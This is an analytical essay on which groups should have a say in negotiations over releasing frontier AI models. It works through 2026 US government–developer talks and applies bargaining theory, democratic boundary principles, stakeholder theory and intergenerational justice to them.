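# Who should be a party to negotiations over frontier AI deployment

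## What a negotiation over frontier AI deployment is, and what it means to be a party

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Deploying such a system means making it available for use, which involves deciding who gets it, with which functions and under which safeguards. For years developers made these decisions alone. In 2026 two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, began to make some of them in talks with the federal government. The release of GPT-5.6, a family of OpenAI models, is a good first case because so much about those talks became public.

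### The release of GPT-5.6

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies two months to design a voluntary scheme for examining the most advanced models before release. The agencies had not finished when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and knew that it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve every customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

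Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the request, according to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Altman also spoke with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in a call that *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) describes as "part of a series of negotiations" between AI executives and officials.

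OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June to about 20 companies, which it did not name. AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that access was limited to the United States. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, then ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to everyone else on 9 July.

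So OpenAI and a small number of officials made the decision. They drew on outside experts, who tried to break the model's safeguards, and preview customers, whose feedback OpenAI wanted before the wide launch, but they did not need either group's agreement. The decision affected far more people, including the companies that did not make the list, ordinary users, security teams abroad, and anyone who runs software that an attacker with the model might break into.

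Those involved dispute even this short account of who decided. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the talks described a green light from the administration, and that a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted." OpenAI's public statement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), is milder than what Altman told his staff, and mentions only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. The executive order gives the official some support on the law, because it contains a clause against reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The law firm Taft quotes the clause in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

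But OpenAI had good reason to take a request seriously. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could not reliably comply and took both offline for everyone. OpenAI then changed its launch at the same administration's request, and said publicly that it did not want the arrangement to last. The administration's influence over the launch matters more for working out who was a party than the absence of a licence does.

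In this report, a negotiation must have at least two sides whose agreement affects what happens. OpenAI seems to have decided alone, without negotiating, when it shelved a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in safety tests. The order against Anthropic began at the opposite extreme, as a command, although talks followed. The GPT-5.6 release falls between these two cases. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes agreements of this sort as the result of a "nominally voluntary negotiation", in which a company that stays away risks unspecified sanctions.

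### What the two sides bargain over

Timing is the most visible item. Under the June order, a developer may give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). An earlier draft had 90 days. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), counts the cut as a minor win for the technology industry, so the length of the window was contested.

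The next issue is access, which includes which customers can use a model, in which countries, and who draws up the list. Under the June order, developers and officials choose early partners together. By mid-July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration dictated the choice for both Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models.

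Safeguards are open to bargaining because they burden honest users. During the GPT-5.6 preview, automatic classifiers checked the model's output as it appeared and could pause an answer while a larger model reviewed the conversation. OpenAI warned that this would sometimes stop legitimate work, particularly in security, where the early steps of defence and attack look alike. Making the checks either stricter or looser would therefore leave someone worse off. Audits raise related questions about who does the checking and who sees the results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports, for instance, that the companies that signed a White House accord in September 2026 have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

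The remaining issues are liability and the sharing of gains. Liability covers who pays when a system does harm and which conduct the law will excuse. The leading developers have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from competition-law penalties when they cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection only to developers who release capable open-weight models (which anyone can download, modify and run) on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Everyone else would get cheaper technology in return. Trump has floated a more direct way of sharing the gains, a government stake in the leading AI companies, through which the American public "essentially becomes a partner with the companies".

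When a negotiation covers several issues, each side can concede on the ones it cares about less. OpenAI accepted a customer list it disliked because it saw this as the "strongest path to broader availability" within weeks, in effect trading access for time. A group that isn't a party can't make such trades, so if it cares about liability and the parties care about dates, the deal will be about dates.

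### Five positions a group can hold

People use the phrase "a seat at the table" loosely, for positions that differ greatly in what they let a group do.

A group that can *block* can stop an agreement on its own. OpenAI was in this position because nobody else could release its model. The government's power to block was less formal. It rested on the threat of what the government might do next, which can work as a veto without any statute behind it. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, the vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said the administration would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

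A group that can *vote* has a say in the decision, but the others can outvote it. On a nine-member board that decides by simple majority, one member's vote is decisive only when the other eight split four to four. If the rule is unanimity, any member can block a decision by voting against it. Nothing in the published accounts of GPT-5.6 resembles a vote. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress and co-author of a bill to regulate AI, votes on legislation, but she could only issue a statement about this release.

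The *parties* to an agreement are the groups that can block it or vote on it, in person or through a representative. A *consulted* group is not a party, because the decision-makers collect its views but are free to ignore them. The preview customers were in this position regarding the date of the wide launch. Even a government with power elsewhere may barely get a hearing and have no influence. When the ban on Anthropic's models took effect, the British government asked the White House for an exemption and learned that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web (2026).

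Some people cannot take part whatever the rules are, because they are too young or not yet born. A *proxy* is a present person or body that speaks for them. A proxy differs from a representative, such as a trade-union negotiator, whose members can give instructions and choose someone new if the results disappoint them. Unborn people can do neither. Calling someone a proxy also doesn't specify how much power they have. A guardian for future generations might hold a veto, a vote, or only the right to send a letter.

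Everyone else whom the agreement touches is *merely affected*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the NATO alliance had access to Anthropic's technology through its Project Glasswing programme and lost it without notice. Affected groups do try to improve their position. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that by early July the EU had a delegation in the United States to work out the scope and level of a regular dialogue that was to include frontier models. Secrecy makes such efforts harder, because outsiders can hardly ask for a better place in a process without knowing its rules. When the agencies completed the testing framework in August, the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing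 AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished.

### The bargaining problem

Economists have a simple model of how parties bargain. Suppose two parties, A and B, can share 100 units of benefit if they agree. The *feasible set* is every combination of payoffs they could agree on, such as 50 each, 70 for A and 30 for B, or a wasteful 40 each with 20 lost. The *disagreement point* is the fallback each party gets if the talks fail. No sensible party accepts less than its fallback, so each judges a deal by how much it gains over that.

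Many splits leave both sides better off than no deal. In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for which one they will, or should, choose. It selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, with each gain measured against that party's fallback.

If both fallbacks are 0, an even split gives the highest product, 50 × 50 = 2,500. A 60/40 split, for example, gives 60 × 40 = 2,400. Suppose A's fallback then rises to 20, perhaps because A has found another partner. A's gain is now its share minus 20, so if A's share is *x*, the quantity to maximise is (*x* − 20)(100 − *x*). An even split gives 30 × 50 = 1,500, a 60/40 split gives 40 × 40 = 1,600, and a 70/30 split gives 50 × 30 = 1,500. The solution has moved from 50/50 to 60/40, although A brings nothing more to the deal than before. In effect, A first takes its 20, and the two then halve the remaining 80.

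If the fallbacks *a* and *b* leave something to gain from a deal, A receives 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2. Lowering B's fallback therefore helps A as much as raising A's own by the same amount, so A can gain by threatening to make B's fallback worse. The action against Anthropic showed OpenAI what might happen if its own negotiation failed. If OpenAI thought its fallback had worsened, then under the model it would concede more. OpenAI did concede, but one case cannot test the prediction, and nobody has measured the payoffs.

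Nash based the product rule, which multiplies the parties' benefits, on four conditions. The parties should not pass up an option that would make one better off without making the other worse off. Parties in identical situations should get the same benefit. The outcome should not depend on the units in which each side measures its benefit. Removing an option the parties would not have chosen should not change their choice. Under Nash's assumptions about the set of possible outcomes, the product rule is the only one that meets all four conditions.

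None of these conditions requires the fallbacks to be fair. A party that enters the talks desperate will leave with less, and the formula does not correct for this. It also has no term for anyone outside the talks.

### Fair among the parties, unfair to others

An *externality* is an effect of an agreement on someone who is not a party to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a quick release is worth 100 to a developer and a government, to divide as they like, but does 60 in harm to hospitals because attackers get the model before the hospitals have repaired their software. A slower release is worth 80 to the two parties and does 10 in harm to the hospitals. With fallbacks of 0 and an equal split, the parties choose the quick release because it gives them 50 each instead of 40. That split is fair between the two of them, but when the hospitals are included, the quick release has a net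 benefit of 40, compared with 70 for the slower one.

If the hospitals could block a deal and the parties could pay them compensation, the choice would change. Compensating the hospitals for a loss of 60 would leave the developer and the government at most 40 to share, whereas the slow release, with a loss of 10, would leave them up to 70, so they would choose it out of self-interest. Externalities can also be positive, as when a safeguard that one government insists on protects people in countries that took no part in the talks.

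The discussion so far concerns the fairness of an *outcome*, meaning how benefits and burdens are distributed. The fairness of a *procedure* is a separate matter, which depends on whether the people entitled to take part could do so on proper terms, under known rules that apply equally to everyone, with some way to challenge a mistake.

The arguments of summer 2026 mix objections to procedure with objections to outcomes. Trahan's complaint about the GPT-5.6 list ("No law. No process. No oversight.") is about procedure, and would stand even if officials had approved exactly the right 20 companies. The same is true of critics' objection, reported by Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that there were no published criteria and no appeal. The security expert Alex Stamos objected to an outcome, the ban on Anthropic's Fable. He had reviewed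 an analysis of the model and found no risks that other publicly available models lacked. If he was right, a flawless hearing before the ban would not have made the ban sensible. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, accepts the result of OpenAI's decision but objects to a private company having made it.

In a fair lottery, the right winner is whoever the draw picks. A release decision can also be judged by its results, because a break-in does the same damage however properly the decision was made. A good procedure still matters to the people who bear that damage, partly because the parties may never learn about harm to people they do not hear from.

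An agreement can therefore be fair in both ways to its parties and unfair to people outside it. The developer and the government in the example may have had equal time, equal information and equal shares, while the hospitals had no say and bore the consequences. This doesn't mean that the hospitals need a veto. Almost every decision affects somebody, and each added veto is one more way for an agreement to collapse, even one that would have protected the group that blocked it. Compensation, a vote, or a duty on the parties to consult them might serve the hospitals better. Two questions remain. Which of the people affected by a deployment should be parties, and with what power? And how does adding another group change the terms and their fairness?

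## Principles for deciding who should be a party

Suppose a developer and a government agree that too few people decide about releases, and propose a vote on who else should join them. Someone must first decide who may take part in that vote, and holding another vote to decide this raises the same question again. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings made this point in 1956, writing that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." Political theorists call this the *boundary problem*, a term the American political scientist Frederick Whelan introduced in 1983. Whelan pointed out that democracy always refers to a definite group of people who govern themselves, but that democratic theory offers no clear guidance on who belongs to the group.

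In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) found the same problem in proposals to build AI systems that act on society's combined ethical views. Anyone who builds such a system must decide on *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to identify those views) and *aggregation* (how to combine them). The designers can't have the system settle standing by consulting people, because they would first have to choose whom it consults. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which women first gained when men voted for it.

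One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car that learns how to drive from its passengers. Passengers like to arrive early, while almost everyone else would benefit if the car used less energy, and a study that Baum cites found that programming alone could change energy efficiency per mile by 13%. Even if the car measured its passengers' wishes perfectly and combined them fairly, it would give no weight to the wishes of people outside it. Similarly, a developer that carefully surveys its preview customers will learn little about the hospitals that were left out of the preview. Whoever decides who has standing can also use that power to get the result they want. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* discusses this danger.

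A good reason for including certain people in a decision can settle who the first members are, provided the reason doesn't depend on an earlier vote. A vote can't settle this, because someone would first have to decide who votes. Five such reasons have serious defenders or are widely used.

### Everyone affected

Under the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) attributes the principle's appeal to its simplicity. The underlying value is self-rule, the idea that people should not have their lives shaped by powers they cannot influence. The principle also seems to solve the boundary problem of who should be included in a decision, because whether a decision affects someone is a factual question that doesn't depend on a list of members.

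Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, states a more careful version of the principle before criticising it. On this version, competent adults should have an equal right to take part if, and only if, the decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. "Significantly" excludes trivial effects. The reference to interests is meant to exclude mere disapproval, such as a believer's distress at how the neighbours live. "Only if" excludes people with nothing at stake. A similar-sounding test from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas requires only that everyone affected *could* accept a rule in a rational discussion. A developer and an official could apply that test by themselves, so it gives nobody else a right to take part.

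Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the people who should have a say in a decision are those it actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects. Under the first option, nobody can know who is entitled to vote until the vote is over, a paradox that Robert Goodin set out in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). Suppose releasing a model immediately would harm only hospitals, and delaying it would harm only small firms that are waiting for it. The hospitals would be entitled to vote only if the decision was to release, and the firms only if it was to delay.

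Goodin proposed including everyone whom any available option could affect. But a developer could spend the same money and engineering time on countless other things, each of which would help or harm someone, so the group grows to include all of humanity. Goodin accepted this and concluded that ideally almost every person alive would have a vote on "virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". Since that is unworkable, he proposed looking for the closest practical arrangement.

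Lagerspetz doubts that "closest" means anything here. If all of humanity can't vote on a release, U.S. voters aren't necessarily the next best group, because the reasons against a world vote may also be reasons against a national one. Someone who wants to keep the principle can go back to the middle option and admit people whom the decision would *probably* and *seriously* affect. This is workable for a release, since security teams can estimate which systems a model would expose, but somebody has to set a threshold for "probably" and "seriously".

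Goodin also thought it harmless to include too many people. If a million people with no stake vote alongside a thousand who have one, he argued, the million will vote more or less at random and cancel one another out. Lagerspetz replies that people with no stake often vote on prejudice or on mistaken ideas of their interests. Even random votes don't reliably cancel out. With a million random votes, the typical gap between the two sides is about 1,000 votes, as large as the whole affected group. If all thousand affected people wanted the same thing, they would still lose about 16% of the time. If they split 60 to 40, the side with 60% would lose about 42% of the time.

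Robert Nozick attacked the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her answer will affect all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Being affected gives the men no right to a say, because the decision is hers. A developer could similarly argue that it owns the model and may sell it to whomever it likes.

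I think that Nozick's example protects a developer's freedom to withhold a model much better than its freedom to release one.

The rejected suitor in Nozick's example is in the same position as before he proposed, but if attackers use the model to break into a hospital's computer systems, the hospital is worse off than if the developer had done nothing. Nozick accepted that people may be owed compensation when others infringe their rights or put them at risk. His objection therefore refutes the claim that being affected in any way entitles someone to a vote, but it doesn't settle what people can demand when the effect is a serious harm.

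### Everyone whom the rules bind

The *all-subjected principle* is narrower. It holds that everyone bound by a rule should have a say in making it. The best argument for it is that coercion must be justified to the people who face it. Lagerspetz traces the principle through the history of the vote, and quotes the French revolutionary Olympe de Gouges, who argued that if women could be sent to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature.

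The principle also has the practical advantage of avoiding Goodin's paradox, because the reach of a law is usually clear before anyone votes on it.

Legal duties and real effects often fall on different people. Lagerspetz, a Finnish academic with little property, remarks that he can neither obey nor disobey many Finnish laws. Conversely, a hospital in Portugal can lose its records to an attack made with an American model, though no American rule applies to the hospital. One possible reply is that each government answers to its own people, and the Portuguese government should raise the matter with Washington. That works only for governments Washington will listen to, and Britain asked for an exemption from the ban on Anthropic's models without success.

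Arrangements like the one for GPT-5.6 pose a further difficulty because they are officially voluntary and so, on a strict reading, subject nobody to anything. It is more sensible to count a company as bound if it faces a credible threat of export controls, since it will behave as if the agreement were mandatory.

This principle has an odd result for foreign users. They would have a better claim to take part in a decision to bar them from using a model than in a decision to release a model that endangers them. A wide release places no rule on them, so they get no say in it. An order that bars foreign nationals from using a model does place a rule on them, at least on those living in the country that issued it.

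### Influence in proportion to stakes

The two principles so far sort people into those who have a say and those who don't. *Democracy and Proportionality*, a 2010 paper by the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey, proposes a sliding scale in which each person's power over a decision is proportional to their stake. A person's stake is how much the choice between the options affects their interests, not how strongly they feel about it. Everyone with a stake gets some power, and someone with no stake gets no vote.

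They argue that equal votes are a special case, suited to national elections because citizens' stakes in them are roughly equal. Where stakes clearly differ, equal votes let people with little to lose overrule people with a great deal to lose, which is a poor way of respecting them equally. Stakes are most unequal in matters of personal liberty. What a person believes is almost entirely that person's business, so nobody else should get a vote on it.

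Brighouse and Fleurbaey also give a small theorem, which the invented release from the previous section can illustrate. The quick release was worth 50 each to the developer and the government and left the hospitals 60 worse off. The slow release was worth 40 each to the developer and the government and left the hospitals 10 worse off. The developer and the government therefore each have a stake of 10 in the choice, and the hospitals have a stake of 50. The quick release wins two to one if each party has one vote, but the slow release wins 50 to 20 if votes are weighted by stakes.

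The margin of 30 equals the difference in total benefit between the two releases (70 against 40), because each voter's weight is what that voter stands to gain or lose. In the general version, the weight of person *i* in a choice between *x* and *y* is |*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|, where *I*ᵢ measures how well the person's interests fare and *f* can make a gain count for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. If everyone votes according to their interests, the weighted vote ranks the options by the sum of the *f* values. It therefore can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which simple majority voting sometimes produces.

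Stakes have to be assessed separately for each pair of options. A user may care a lot whether a model is released at all but hardly care whether it is released in June or July. Using one fixed set of weights for a whole negotiation would misstate people's stakes in most of the individual choices.

The proposal also has consequences for developers and governments. Technical expertise earns no extra votes, since knowing how a model works confers no right to speak for other people's interests. Experts should influence decisions by persuading voters. Power that comes from threats or bribes counts as illegitimate, and the first remedy is to remove it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also discuss the option of leaving, which is how customers put pressure on a company. They think it can replace a vote only in large, anonymous groups and for decisions that don't need to reflect people's interests in much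 detail. A dissatisfied user can leave by cancelling a subscription, but a water company has no similar way to avoid being attacked.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a vote is still needed even when we can estimate people's stakes, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which way they lean. Hospitals, for example, have a large stake in a model's release, but some might want the model early to find their own weak points, and others might want everyone to wait.

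It is harder to decide who should measure the stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want stakes measured by a theory of justice, but the parties may disagree about justice as much as they do about the release. Voters have no reason to misreport their preferences once the weights are fixed, but they have good reason to exaggerate their stakes before then. The dispute over who should be included then becomes a dispute over how much weight each party gets.

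Weights can also leave some voters with no influence. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give the example of a voter with one vote who can never change the result because three others have two votes each. In the release example, the hospitals voting as a bloc hold 50 of the 70 votes and win every time. Brighouse and Fleurbaey treat exact proportionality as a guideline and say the difference between weight and influence shrinks in large electorates. A negotiation with three parties is much smaller, so it may be better to use stakes to decide who takes part and how much protection they need, rather than to set exact weights.

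### Contribution to the joint gain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier saw morality as a bargain that rational people would make for mutual advantage. Cooperation produces a surplus, which is whatever people get together beyond what they could get separately, and those who help to produce it have a claim to a share. This view is appealing because each party does better by cooperating than by walking away, so each has a reason to keep the agreement even when nobody is forcing them to.

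People who can contribute nothing have no place in such a bargain. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual advantage therefore excludes the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth. Many readers consider this reason enough to reject the theory. As a rule for choosing parties, it would give the most favorable positions to those who already have the most to offer.

Gauthier's *proviso* softens this somewhat. It forbids people to better their own position through dealings that worsen someone else's, unless they must do so to avoid becoming worse off themselves. A person's position is worsened if they fare worse than they would have in the other's absence. Gauthier applied the proviso before bargaining starts, so that nobody can bargain with what they gained by coercion. In his example, slaves who agree to keep serving their masters in return for an end to coercion have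 no reason to keep serving once the coercion ends.

The proviso cancels what a party gains by threatening to make another worse off. In the previous section's example, two parties with fallbacks of 0 divided 100 and got 50 each. If A could threaten to push B's fallback down to −20, Nash's rule would give A 60. The proviso returns B's fallback to 0, because that is what B would have without A, and each party gets 50 again. Similarly, a government would have to give up any concessions it obtained by threatening a company with unjustified sanctions. But sanctions might be justified if they prevented a dangerous release, since that could protect people from being made worse off.

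It is less clear whether the proviso applies to the hospitals. They would be safer if the developer did not exist, and the developer earns money from a product whose risks they bear. But criminals do the damage, and the developer's income does not depend on it. Even if the proviso applies, it may require only safeguards or compensation, which would protect the hospitals without making them parties.

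The principle of contribution may also bring in more people than developers expect. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 people who influence AI systems without a direct contract, including data workers, activists and developers. They note that many people contribute to AI systems simply by being online. Someone whose posts or code helped to train a model can claim to have contributed to what it can do. Removing one person's work would change almost nothing, but there would be no model without everyone's. These contributors can gain leverage by organising, as Reddit's volunteer moderators did when they closed more than 8,000 forums to the public in a protest over the company's data deals with AI firms.

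### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Business scholars have approached the question from the manager's side of the desk. The usual definition of a *stakeholder* is anyone who can affect an organisation's aims or whom those aims affect, which covers nearly everyone. Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, tried to explain which of these people managers actually attend to. They proposed three attributes:

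- *Power* is the ability to get the organisation to do what it otherwise would not, through force, money or symbols such as prestige.
- *Legitimacy* is a general perception that a group's actions or claims are proper by society's standards.
- *Urgency* means that delay is unacceptable to the group and that the claim is critical to it.

Managers give a group more attention the more of three attributes they see in it: power, legitimacy and urgency. Groups with one attribute can expect little attention, and those with all three come first. A group with a legitimate and urgent claim but no power is "dependent", because it needs someone else to take up its cause. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska, local residents were in this position until the state government and the courts acted for them.

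The theory's strength is that it takes account of how organisations behave, since a list of ideal parties is of little use if nobody with power has a reason to invite them. The objection is that power explains why people get attention without showing that they deserve it. Mitchell and colleagues partly anticipate this by using the attributes to identify whom managers *should* notice, but presenting the ranking only as an account of whom managers *do* notice. Read that way, the theory is a warning about whose claims will be missed. People may also be unaware that they have a stake, as in Mitchell and colleagues' example of people who live beside a nuclear plant and don't know it is about to melt down. The owners of vulnerable software are in a similar position if the developer and the government keep their test results secret.

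*Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance* (Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the theory that adds harm to power, legitimacy and urgency. It applies this version to software that predicts whether people awaiting trial will commit crimes. Those people have little power over the courts, but the software can harm them directly and their claim is urgent, so groups able to represent them should take part. Judges and experts in prediction qualify through legitimacy, and officials mainly through power. Adding harm makes it easier for a powerless group to qualify, which moves the theory closer to the all-affected principle.

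Some critics would drop the word "stakeholder" altogether. In *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), a think tank, argues for speaking instead of *rights-holders*, meaning people whose lives and interests AI systems materially affect, often without their knowledge or consent. It objects that companies consult communities and collect their information but keep the power. A company can decide that other interests outweigh a stakeholder's, but it is supposed to respect a right. IHRB wants enforceable deals where possible, such as agreements that commit the builder of a data centre to local jobs and environmental protection, though it concedes that these depend on a community's bargaining power.

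Calling people rights-holders instead of stakeholders does not settle who should be a party. IHRB defines rights-holders by material effects, which leaves open how far the group extends. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in an AI system that is open to the public, and one could ask the same about rights-holders. A right can also be protected without making its holder a party to the negotiations, for instance by a court that awards damages. The term is most useful when it leads someone to name the right and say who can enforce it.

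### One release under all five principles

A developer whose model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws could release it to everyone next week, or first give it for a month to people who can repair vulnerable systems. The table shows who would be a party to negotiations over that choice under each principle. The last row, unlike the others, is a prediction of who will get attention, not a claim about who is entitled to it.

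| Principle | Developers | Users | Operators of vulnerable systems | Displaced workers | Citizens of other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if losing work is likely and serious | Yes, if the model exposes systems they rely on; all of them on Goodin's reading |
| All subjected | Yes, if the terms bind them in practice | Yes, if access rules bind them | Only if the deal gives them duties | No, unless the deal regulates their work | Not for a wide release; possibly if the deal shuts them out |
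| Proportion to stakes | Yes | Yes, with little weight each | Yes, with heavy weight | Yes, with little weight on the date | Yes, according to their exposure |
| Contribution | Yes | Yes, if their payments or feedback add to the gain | Yes, if the plan needs their repairs | Only if their work helped to build the model | Only if they supply something the release needs |
| Salience | Yes | Large customers, mostly | Only with a powerful ally | Only if they organise | Only if their government has leverage |

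Developers qualify under every principle, and users under most of them. The operators have a strong claim under two principles with different foundations and a conditional claim under a third, yet in current practice they are at most among the preview customers. The all-subjected principle excludes them, but it was designed for laws, and the main effect of a release is not legal.

The choice of principle can decide the release date. With the invented figures, the developer and the government choose the quick release if they are the only parties, while weighting by stakes produces the slow one. The all-affected principle with equal votes could produce either, depending on who counts as a voter. The hospitals lose two to one if they share a single vote, but win a hundred to two if a hundred of them vote separately. Weighting by stakes avoids this problem because a hundred hospitals with a stake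 of 0.5 each have a total weight of 50 whether they vote together or separately.

The principles also imply different kinds of power. Affected people can each have a vote, but giving each of them a veto would stop nearly every release. Contributors who can't be replaced have something closer to a veto. Operators might have that leverage if the release plan depended on their repairs, but they would lose it once the developer decided to go ahead without them.

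How much displaced workers have at stake depends on the agenda. Someone whose job the model will take over has little at stake in a one-month delay, which only postpones the loss, but a great deal at stake in talks about retraining, compensation or a public share of the profits. If the parties keep those subjects off the agenda, they can exclude workers and still claim to have chosen participants by how much they have at stake.

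The principles differ most over citizens of other states. A hospital in Lisbon and one in Boston may run the same software and face the same attackers. The all-affected principle and proportionality give them equal claims if they are equally exposed. Under the all-subjected principle, the Boston hospital can at least press its own government to bring it into the talks, while the Lisbon hospital depends on whether Portugal or the EU can get access to the US government.

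## Future people and others who cannot speak for themselves

The hospital in Lisbon can write to Washington or ask its own government to complain. People who will be born in 2090 can do neither, although some decisions about AI may affect them more than they affect anyone alive today. The all-affected principle gives them a claim to take part, but the bargaining model has no obvious place for them.

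### Why future people fit badly into a bargain

Let A be everyone alive today and B everyone born after they have died, and suppose again that the two have 100 units to share. If the talks fail, A can use all 100, so A's fallback is 100. No deal can improve on that, and B gets nothing. Philosophers call this the *non-reciprocity problem*. Living people can help or harm later people, who have nothing to offer in return and no way to threaten anyone. Many living people will leave something to their descendants anyway, but as a gift whose size they choose themselves.

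The fallback of future people is also hard to define, because large decisions change who is born. Parents who conceive a month later have a different child. After a few generations, a quick release of a powerful AI system could lead to a population that has nobody in common with the one a slow release would have produced. Someone born after the quick release can't complain that it left them worse off, since they wouldn't otherwise exist. This is the *non-identity problem*, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

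Nash's bargaining rule measures each party's gain from what they would have without a deal, so it has no starting point for a person who exists only if the parties reach a particular deal. If that starting point were set to zero, any life slightly better than nothing would count as a gain, and a proxy for future people would have to welcome almost any terms. The number of future people also depends on the deal, so the proxy can't say how many people they represent.

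Gosseries (2024), in *What is Intergenerational Justice?*, describes three responses to the non-identity problem. One is to redefine "harm". Another relies on the overlap between generations, so it covers only duties to people whose lives will overlap with ours. The third, which Gosseries prefers, is to argue that an act can wrong people without harming them. In *Democracy and Future Generations* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy mentions a fourth option, giving rights to future people as a type, whoever they turn out to be.

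This kind of approach can replace the missing fallback with a standard that applies to whoever is alive. Gosseries contrasts two ways to set that standard. If the living inherited an average of ten units per person of whatever matters, they might owe the next generation ten per person as well, or only five if five are enough for a decent life. A proxy could defend either figure without knowing who the future people are, though the total owed would still depend on how many of them there are.

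Nobody knows what future people will want. Jamison (2026) asks in *Acting on the Voicelessness Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* whether a proxy should judge their lives by today's values or by the values they will probably hold. People alive today also shape those future values. A generation could raise its children to expect very little and then leave them very little, and Gosseries denies that this would satisfy justice. He suggests measuring what we owe future people partly by their objective needs, which depends less on information they can't give us.

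### Help from overlapping lives

Gauthier's bargain for mutual advantage leaves out the unborn, but he thought the living would still have a selfish reason to provide for them, because generations overlap. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius 1999) illustrates this with a family. Your daughter will need care from your nephew, who isn't born yet and whom you may never meet. He will provide it only if he has £10,000 in the bank. If you don't set the money aside for him, your daughter will save for her own old age instead of looking after you. If paying for your care would cost more than £10,000, you are better off saving for your nephew.

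The philosopher Joseph Heath turned this into a repeated game, and Arrhenius examines a simplified version. Four people are alive at any time. Each lives for four periods of 20 years, and a newborn replaces the oldest at the end of each period. They share a cornfield. If *x* people work, each worker gets 2*x* and each shirker gets 2*x* + 3. If nobody works, everyone gets 3. The oldest person always shirks, since nobody can punish them later, and the other three work as long as nobody has ever shirked before their own last period. A worker then gets 6 in each of the first three periods and 9 in the last, for a lifetime total of 27. Someone who shirks at the start gets 7 and then 3 in each remaining period, for a total of 16.

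Suppose the people in the first period use a fertiliser that immediately raises the return on work from 2*x* to 3*x* but permanently kills the soil in the fifth period. Heath reasons backwards from the fifth period. Nobody will work a dead field, so in the fourth period nobody fears punishment and everyone shirks. The same then happens in the third period, and so on back to the first, where the people who used the fertiliser lose their own harvest. Future people therefore seem to be able to threaten earlier people after all.

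Arrhenius doubts that this backward reasoning is reliable, and he also shows how easily the living can escape the threat. If the soil recovers after a single dead period, cooperation survives. Someone born just before the bad period gets 22 by following the rules and at most 14 by shirking, so the first group keeps its larger harvest without being penalised. Cooperation would also survive a fertiliser that left the field yielding barely more than 3 for ever, because later people would still do slightly better by cooperating.

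The first group could even empty the rivers of fish, so that later people who refused to cooperate would get 0 instead of 3. Later people would then cooperate for a return of only 1. Like a threat, this makes refusing worse for them, and nobody is there to object on their behalf.

How long the damage can last depends on how narrowly the population is divided into generations, which is an arbitrary choice. If four generations are alive at once, the living can get away with harm that lasts for two generations. If eight are alive at once, as in Heath's own version, they can get away with harm that lasts for six. Under this argument, selfish people have a reason to avoid an AI release that would end economic cooperation for good, but none to avoid one that would leave their great-grandchildren much poorer.

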